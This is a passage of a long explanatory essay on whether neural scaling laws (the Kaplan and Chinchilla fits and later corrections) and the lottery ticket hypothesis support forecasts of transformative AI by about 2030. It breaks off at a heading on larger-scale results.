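# Are scaling laws and the lottery ticket hypothesis evidence for transformative AI within a few years?

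## The argument and its terms

Scaling laws describe a measured pattern in machine learning, in which a neural network's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as researchers enlarge the network and train it with more data and computation. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that would have matched its accuracy if trained alone from the same starting values. Many forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely on scaling laws, and some writers have cited lottery tickets as a reason why larger networks do better. Together, the two ideas seem to support the view that AI will transform the world within a few years, but that view also depends on many other assumptions, because a curve of prediction errors doesn't include dates or economic effects.

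### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Numbers go in, pass through layers of multiplication and addition with a simple nonlinear operation between the layers, and other numbers come out. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

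The training loss measures how badly the network predicts. For each token in the text, take the probability p that the network gave to the token that in fact came next, and compute −ln p. The loss L is the average over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Loss is measured in nats. A network's loss is 0.69 nats when it gives the right token a 50% chance, and 4.6 nats when it gives the right token a 1% chance. No network could bring the average loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The average loss on any body of text therefore has a floor, and the part above the floor is called the reducible loss.

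Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, works out for each parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. Any rules of grammar or facts about history that the finished network reflects are there because they helped to lower the loss, not because a programmer supplied them.

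Training compute is the total amount of this arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense transformer, a standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the adjustments takes about four more operations. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a broad scientific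 assessment. That would be about three hundred times GPT-3's compute.

Pretraining, the first phase of training, uses next-token prediction on a huge body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the same parameters using chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the same assessment, reports that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training. This matters for the argument because the scaling laws at issue describe pretraining.

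### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the definition that much of the later literature follows. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. Transformative AI, in his rough version, is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. His more detailed version requires at least one of the following:

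- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a change.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other technology centred on AI that is advanced enough to drive such a change itself.

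In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the same organisation, defined transformative AI numerically, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy now doubles in about 25 years, growing roughly 2.8% a year. With transformative AI, it would double every two and a half years, growing about 32% a year.

This is an enormous claim. The Gradient's sceptical essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam engines, electricity, computers and the internet. Growth per head in one country is not the same as growth in world output, but the comparison gives the right sense of size. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*,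 Muehlhauser complained that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller, such as a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), unlike transformative AI, usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human can. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, distinguishes transformative AI by the scale and speed of the change it brings, and AGI by its versatility. A system could be one without being the other. Karnofsky imagined systems that read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology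 as much as the industrial revolution did, but lack many human abilities. Conversely, an AGI that cost far more to run than a human worker might change little.

High scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are limited evidence that AI will transform the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models AI's economic effect mainly using the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much more productive it makes them at each task, and how far it replaces labour rather than assisting it. A benchmark score gives some indication of the productivity gain per task, but almost no indication of how widely firms will use the system. The paper also notes that published estimates of AI's future effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude.

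Critics have found the definition of transformative AI too loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. The objection is fair, and the looseness matters in practice because forecasters have changed the threshold over time. In a later post for lay readers, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky concentrated on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Cotra set a lower threshold in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She had come to think that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If the field were ten years from producing an AI scientist, AI developers that made it ten times faster would cut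 that to one year. A lower threshold brings the date closer without any new experimental result, so two forecasts that differ by a decade may disagree only about the target.

Here, "short timelines" means the view that transformative AI has a better than even chance of arriving by about 2030. Usage varies. *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, a report published with the research group Convergence Analysis, uses 2035, and an argument that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2035 doesn't show that it will probably arrive by 2030. We follow Muehlhauser in dating arrival to when systems exist that would have transformative effects once people put them to work, though the effects themselves could come years later.

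### From a fitted curve to a claim about ability

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or training compute. Further measurements can confirm or refute it. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more compute, data and parameters, in kinds of network that people already know how to build, will keep producing more general ability.

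*The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which the essay attributed to the laboratory DeepMind as of 2020, researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece will scale once they have it. The argument for short timelines needs something near the strong form, because a fitted curve can't be used to predict how long researchers will take to discover several missing pieces.

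The essay infers ability from loss by describing what a model learns at each stage of training, with loss measured in bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats, and a token usually covers several characters). A random guesser needs 8 bits to predict each character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to around 5, and learning which words exist, with some punctuation and plurals, lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words takes it below 3. At about 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2, the samples sound human for a few sentences. People given the same prediction task reach roughly 0.7. The essay argues that the remaining gap consists of everything the model still gets wrong, including causes and effects, who is alive and who is dead, and where an argument is heading. A model that closed the gap would have to handle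 all of these.

The essay estimates that a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" improves on one that guesses at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. A tiny fall in the loss late in training may therefore reflect an important new ability or just better-memorised trivia, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two. The essay projects that a successor to GPT-3 might cut the loss by another 30% or so. On what abilities that would bring, it says "I don't know", and adds that nobody else knew either, as far as its author was aware.

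### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument from scaling laws and lottery tickets to short timelines runs as follows.

1. The training loss keeps falling predictably as developers increase parameters, data and compute.
2. Lottery tickets supply a mechanism for this. A larger network contains more candidate subnetworks, so it is more likely to contain a good one, and that is a reason to expect the fall to continue beyond the range that anyone has measured.
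3. Lower loss brings new abilities.
4. The new abilities will include transformative ones, at a loss that training can actually reach.
5. The inputs to training can grow by the necessary amount within a few years.
6. So transformative AI will probably arrive by about 2030.

Step 2 is meant to strengthen step 1, but the argument survives without it. A regularity can be reliable before anyone has explained it, and engineers often extrapolate from unexplained curves. An explanation also adds less for people who are already confident in step 1. Someone who gives it a 95% chance of holding over the next few years can gain at most five percentage points from any explanation. Even proponents offer this explanation tentatively. *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that big models work because they contain a vast number of small sub-models, one of which is likely to solve the problem, but it names the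 lottery ticket hypothesis as only one part of "some mix" of ideas.

*Pathways to short TAI timelines* reduces much the same reasoning to two claims: that compute will remain the main driver of progress in language models until transformative AI, and that the available compute will grow fast enough. Sceptics reply to the first that data or algorithms will become the bottleneck, and to the second that growth in compute will slow or that the amount required is out of reach. The longer version is useful because the first claim combines three claims with very different support: that loss falls as compute grows, that falling loss brings abilities, and that those abilities are the ones that matter.

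The argument's length also makes its conclusion harder to establish, because steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 must all hold. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For this argument alone to make the conclusion more likely than not, each step needs a chance of about 84% on average. The conclusion could still be true if the argument fails. *Pathways* also describes scenarios in which scaling stalls but AI systems that improve AI continue to make progress, and others that depend on some new approach.

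### When a finding counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it turns prior odds into posterior odds by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, and then learns that the loss has kept falling as the scaling laws predict. She thinks this was 90% probable if short timelines are true and 80% probable if they are false, since loss could fall as predicted for years even if transformative AI is decades away. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so her odds rise to about 0.28 and her probability to about 22%. A finding that is about as probable under one view as the other is weak evidence between them, however impressive it is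 and however many times researchers confirm it.

The opposite result would have changed her estimate more. The loss had a 10% chance of ceasing to fall if short timelines are true and a 20% chance if they are false, so seeing it stop would have cut her probability of short timelines from 20% to about 11%. Believers in short timelines can reasonably point out that the loss could have stopped falling and didn't, though sceptics can reasonably reply that this is weak evidence.

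How much a result changes people's views depends on what they expected. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes GPT-3 as a surprise. Its author had thought that the curves were starting to bend and that by about 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on the curve. Cotra had already assigned an 80% chance that scaled-up versions of 2020 techniques would be enough for a transformative model. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which a footnote converts to a likelihood ratio of 3.05. Yet she wrote that two more years of successful scaling had increased her confidence only modestly, because her model already assumed that success. She lists her reasons for the change roughly in order of importance, with a lower bar for what counts as transformative first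 and continued scaling fifth.

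## Scaling laws for training loss

The first step of the argument is that training loss keeps falling predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute. The evidence is a set of power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If doubling a network's size cuts the loss by 5%, doubling it again cuts the remaining loss by 5%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the slope of the line is the exponent. A straight line is easy to extend beyond the last measurement, which makes scaling laws attractive for forecasting but also easy to misuse.

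### The laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the first systematic measurements on transformers. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The datasets ranged from 22 million to about 23 billion tokens, and the training compute spanned about eight orders of magnitude. When only one of these three inputs was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in that input.

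| Input | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Fall in loss per doubling | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |

The last two columns follow from the exponents. With an exponent of a, halving the loss takes 2^(1/a) times as much input, so even an exponent of 0.1 means 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much. Although these returns are very poor, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the laws' influence to the fact that they held over so many orders of magnitude that developers could use cheap models to predict the loss of an expensive one.

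The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. With the parameter count held fixed, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with the loss on the training distribution. The kind of network mattered more, since LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The paper is therefore good evidence that scale matters more than fine detail within one family of networks, but poor evidence about networks in general.

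Kaplan and colleagues also predicted that their own laws would fail. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model and little of it to train on more data. The data would then grow so slowly that, under the data law, the loss could fall only as C^−0.03, where C is compute, while the compute law predicted that it would fall as C^−0.05. The two laws would conflict beyond roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, though these estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, within a factor of three of that point, and the largest runs today use more than a hundred times as much compute as that point.

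### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Developers followed the 2020 advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, but was trained on about the same number of tokens, 300 billion. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued that such models were much too large for their data. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, to find which combination of size and data gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

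They estimated the answer in three ways. One was to train each size of model for several different lengths of time and pick out, at every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss. Another was to fix nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and vary the model size within each. Small models did badly because they lacked capacity, large ones because the budget paid for too few tokens, and the best size lay in a clear valley between. The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

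L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Because this formula includes a floor, unlike the 2020 laws, its exponents describe how fast the reducible loss falls rather than the whole loss. That is why they are much larger (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data in the original fit) and aren't directly comparable with the 2020 exponents of 0.076 and 0.095.

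The best split of compute comes out of the formula with a little algebra. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, which leaves 6 × N × D about the same. The parameter term shrinks by α% of itself and the data term grows by β% of itself. The split is optimal when these changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

It follows that the best model size grows with compute as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. All three methods came close to that, with model-size exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper. For ten times the compute, the earlier rule gave a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data, while the new rule gave roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

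Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning rate schedule Kaplan and colleagues used contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually shrink it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and took losses from partway through as the results of shorter runs, when the learning rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the 2020 models had under 100 million parameters, and that the relation between compute and the best loss bends slightly at larger sizes.

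Later work points to other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 rule and traced the discrepancy to three choices. The compute count left out the network's last layer, the warm-up period (in which the learning rate rises from near zero) was too long for small models, and the optimiser settings did not vary with model size. Correcting these choices brought their results close to the Chinchilla rule, and carefully matching the learning-rate decay to each run was not essential. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews this study alongside one by Pearce and Song, which looked at the decision not to count embedding parameters.

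Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule on a big model. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. This is better evidence than another well-fitting curve, because it tested a prediction about a model far larger than any in the fit. But it was only one comparison, and it was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla used a slightly different optimiser and had seen four times as much text, some of which may have overlapped with the tests. *Evaluating the Robustness* perturbed the original analysis in several ways and concluded that the rule still holds.

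### A corrected fit, and what it gives

The formula's published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce them. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a figure in the DeepMind paper, where each colour represented a model's loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its confidence intervals were also too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

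There turned out to be two causes. The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. And the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have summed them, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

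The old constants implied that the best result needs about 70 training tokens per parameter. This conflicted with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, which used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which supports the rule.

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the parameter term is 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478, or 0.081 nats, and the data term is 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658, or 0.075 nats. Their sum, the reducible loss, is about 0.157 nats. The table applies the same formula to other combinations of parameters and tokens, with each figure rounded separately. GPT-3 and Gopher trained on other mixes of text, so their rows are the formula's estimates for models of those sizes, not measured losses.

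| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (as GPT-3) | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.191 |
| 280 billion (as Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| 70 billion (as Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 |

The last row has ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, so it uses a hundred times the compute, or about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The reducible loss falls by 56%, but the total loss, which includes the floor, falls by only about 4%, from 1.97 nats to 1.89. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. An ideal predictor would reach 16.2%.

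With the best split of compute between model size and data, the reducible loss falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), a formula that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also derives. With the corrected constants, αβ/(α+β) is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, far less than the millionfold increase needed to halve the whole loss under the 2020 law.

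The exponents that describe the loss are easy to confuse with the ones that describe how to split compute. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.46 and 0.51 as Chinchilla's loss exponents, but these match numbers that the original paper reports for the split. With an exponent of 0.46, ten times the parameters would remove 65% of the parameter term in the loss, compared with 55% under the corrected fit.

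Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more text than the best split calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes more compute than Chinchilla did, but by the formula its reducible loss would be 0.205 nats, which is higher than Chinchilla's. Its parameter term alone is 0.173, so no amount of extra text would bring it level with Chinchilla. Growth in training compute therefore lowers loss at the rate above only if developers choose the split that minimizes loss.

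### What the formula leaves out

The scaling law L(N, D) does not include time, so a forecaster who wants to predict a date also needs an estimate of how fast N and D will grow. The hundredfold increase in the table takes two years if training compute grows tenfold a year, and nearly seven if it doubles each year.

The formula also doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth fall in loss to the smooth growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it. By the corrected fit, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla should differ by only about 0.026 nats, but Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU. It also did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088 nats, more than three times the gap between these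 two models. This suggests that the increase could matter a good deal in practice, but the formula doesn't show which subjects would improve.

The formula also isn't guaranteed to hold outside the range of the runs used to fit it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. The last row of the table is a very long extrapolation, with nearly 20,000 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues compared. Although both laws fit their own data well, at that scale the 2020 compute law would give a loss of about 1.4 nats, while the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 1.89. The two papers used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that size is mostly due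 to the 2020 law's lack of a floor.

### Bends, breaks and repeated data

A power law can change slope. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such curves in 2022, under the name of broken neural scaling laws. With a single break, at scale d, it reads:

L − E = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input. The formula behaves like a power law with exponent c₀ when x is well below d and exponent c₀ + c₁ when x is well above d, and f sets how gradual the change is. If c₁ is negative, progress slows after the break. A developer whose runs all lie well below d can fit c₀ very accurately and still learn almost nothing about c₁.

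The founding papers report mild bends in their own trends. Kaplan and colleagues found a conspicuous lump in the compute curve where the best model went from one layer to two, and they left one-layer models out of the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues got somewhat different trends when they fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their runs separately. They did not correct for this, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Each bend appeared within the range of a single study, so a forecaster should expect others in ranges with no published results.

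Repeated data is a more predictable problem. The runs behind the Chinchilla formula used less than one full pass over the training text, so D counts fresh tokens. Developers can reuse text when fresh text runs short, but the formula then no longer applies without modification. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on subsets of different sizes. The loss on unseen text at first followed that of a run with unlimited data, then diverged as the model began to memorise its training text at the expense of general patterns.

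In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how repeating training text affects the loss, in experiments with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. Up to about four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as well as the same number of fresh tokens. After that, each further pass helped less, and eventually extra compute gave no improvement. If the same held at larger scale, four passes over 3.5 trillion tokens of distinct text could stand in for the 14 trillion in the table. Repetition would therefore stretch the supply of text about fourfold, but it would still run short eventually, and how soon depends on how much text there is.

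The constants in a scaling law change with the architecture and the training text. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* notes that extrapolation typically requires models that share an architecture and a training distribution and differ only in size and amount of training. Some results carry over to other data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other datasets and found that the best model size grew with compute to the power 0.50 for a different web collection and 0.53 for computer code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which higher-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

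Outside language, the formula still fits, but with very different exponents. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), on data from individual biological cells, fitted exponents of 0.81 for parameters and 0.57 for data. *Predict before you train* (2026), on simulated or recorded particle collisions, found a data exponent much smaller than Chinchilla's. The formula's fit across such different data supports step 1, because it makes the formula less likely to be an accident of English web text. But because the exponents vary, forecasters can't assume that those for one kind of data apply to another.

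*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law describes well-tuned training runs and does not predict the loss of a badly configured one. This makes the law hard to refute with a single disappointing model, because the developers may have chosen the wrong settings.

### How well the fits extrapolate

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) suggests that the available data determine the curve only loosely. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-constant formula by the standard method to four published series of training runs: the Chinchilla points that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the runs Meta reported with its Llama 3 models, an open project called Delphi, and another series from 2025. They then searched for other sets of constants that matched the measurements at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times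 the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves.

Some of this arises because the standard fitting method doesn't reliably find the best constants, but better fitting doesn't eliminate it. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

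The disagreement looks much smaller when measured in loss. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, at the scale of the table's last row, a fourteenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.026 nats. The disagreement therefore matters fairly little for predicting the next model's loss, but it matters much more for predicting when the loss will reach a certain level. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a factor of 14 would be about two years of growth and a factor of 146 about three and a half, which are long delays for an argument about the next few years.

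The usual error bars don't capture this uncertainty. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports a simulation in which standard 95% intervals had only 61% joint coverage at scales beyond the fitted range. Joint coverage requires the intervals to be right at every scale at once, so some shortfall was expected, but this one is large. The floor is especially hard to estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for theirs, close to half the reducible loss in the table's last row. The original paper's unrounded constants give a model of that size a total loss of 1.81 nats, slightly below the corrected fit's floor. In the particle-physics study, the fitted floor was near zero, although the true floor is known to be positive.

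The Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, may need changing. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 paper's way of coupling parameters and data. On one large public grid of runs, the new formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, in the paper's units, and to more data from 1.98 to 0.88. It barely helped at the most distant points, where the error fell from 2.46 to 2.32. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, however, the new formula cut the error at those points from 9.8 to 1.6.

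Other results are more encouraging. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws exist even for models of a few million parameters, though it advises extrapolating them with care. The Delphi project claims a successful long extrapolation. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosting company's copy of the model's description, cites the project's report, by Will Held and the Marin Community, as "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit". Delphi is also one of the four series for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found a wide spread of equally good curves. The two Delphi findings are compatible, since a curve can turn out to be right even if the data would have allowed many others. But a forecaster has to choose a curve before seeing which one works.

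The evidence above comes from models that outsiders can examine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts, training tokens or fitted constants for their leading models. The best-known public evidence that their internal scaling laws work is OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's loss, which dates from 2023. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the slope has changed at 10^26 FLOP, where the loss floor lies for the text these companies now use, or how much of their recent progress in pretraining came from scale rather than better data and methods. Continued spending on larger runs suggests that people inside the companies still find the curves encouraging, but companies can have other reasons to spend.

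On the public evidence, the loss will very likely keep falling over the next hundredfold increase in compute, provided that developers increase parameters and fresh data together. How much it will fall is much less certain. If the corrected fit still applied to today's models, using 100 times the compute in the table's last row would lower the reducible loss from 0.069 nats to 0.030, a change about as large as the standard error on the floor.

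## The lottery ticket hypothesis and its experiments

Scaling laws describe how fast the loss falls as networks grow, but not why it falls. Step 2 of the argument takes its explanation from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which came from research on shrinking trained networks. Most of the experiments used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models. People now use the name for several claims, some much better supported than others.

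### Pruning and the original experiment

Pruning a trained network means deleting some of its weights, in practice by fixing them at zero. The most common rule deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. After some further training, a network pruned this way can often match its original accuracy with 90% of its weights removed.

Before 2018, the accepted reason for training the large network first was that pruned networks are hard to train from the start. Networks seemed to need far more weights to learn a task than to perform it, because when researchers gave the surviving connections new random weights and trained the small network alone, it usually learned more slowly than the large one and ended up less accurate.

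Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, changed one detail of this experiment. They put each surviving connection back to the random value it had started with in the large network. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Delete a share of the remaining weights, typically 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
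4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, then go back to step 3 and repeat until few enough weights remain.

A mask m is a list with a 1 for every weight kept and a 0 for every weight deleted. If the full network's starting weights are θ₀, the smaller network starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that for a dense network with random starting weights, there is a mask m of mostly zeros such that the network starting from m ⊙ θ₀ becomes at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

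### Results on small networks

The simplest test in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Seven rounds of pruning left 21.1% of the weights, or about 56,000. This subnetwork was more accurate than the full network and reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner. Accuracy peaked at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's, when 13.5% of the weights remained. After fifteen rounds, with 3.6% of the weights left, or about 9,600, the subnetwork did about as well as the full network.

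The most important control used the same mask but drew new random starting weights from the same distribution. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the same subnetwork with redrawn weights and was half a percentage point more accurate. Half a point is a lot because the full network already gets about 98% of the digits right. The redrawn networks became less accurate than the full network once only 21.1% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets did so only at 2.9%.

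This shows that the mask isn't enough without the starting values. It doesn't show that the starting values were lucky in themselves, as the word "lottery" suggests. The mask came from a training run that began at those values, so the two were bound to suit each other to some extent. Frankle and Carbin tested one simple explanation, that the winning weights had started close to their final values, and found that these weights moved further during training than the others.

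The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Three small convolutional networks gained between 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points of accuracy at the best level of pruning, and stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of their weights remained.

At the standard learning rate of 0.1, the procedure found no winning tickets in two deeper networks: VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, and a 20-layer residual network. (The paper calls the residual network ResNet-18, but Frankle admits in *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"* that it was really ResNet-20.) Raising the learning rate gradually from zero solved the problem for VGG-19, and Frankle and Carbin then found tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. For the residual network, this worked at a peak rate of 0.03 but not at 0.1. Because the results depend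 on how the networks are trained, there is reason for caution about extending the hypothesis to neural networks in general.

### Three claims that people confuse

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network contains, at the start of training, a subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support it well for small image classifiers, and Frankle describes the original finding as one about small vision networks.

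In their lottery ticket conjecture, Frankle and Carbin proposed that ordinary training by gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a subnetwork with good starting weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They said they had not tested this empirically. The hypothesis doesn't imply the conjecture. Even if a subnetwork could match the full network when trained alone, ordinary training changes every weight at once, and the finished network may depend on many weights outside any such subnetwork. Step 2 of the argument for short timelines relies on the conjecture rather than the hypothesis.

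The strong lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well, even though none of its weights have been trained. Mathematicians have proved versions of this claim. The conjecture remains unproven, although these proofs sometimes give people the impression that it has been proved too.

### What happened at larger scale

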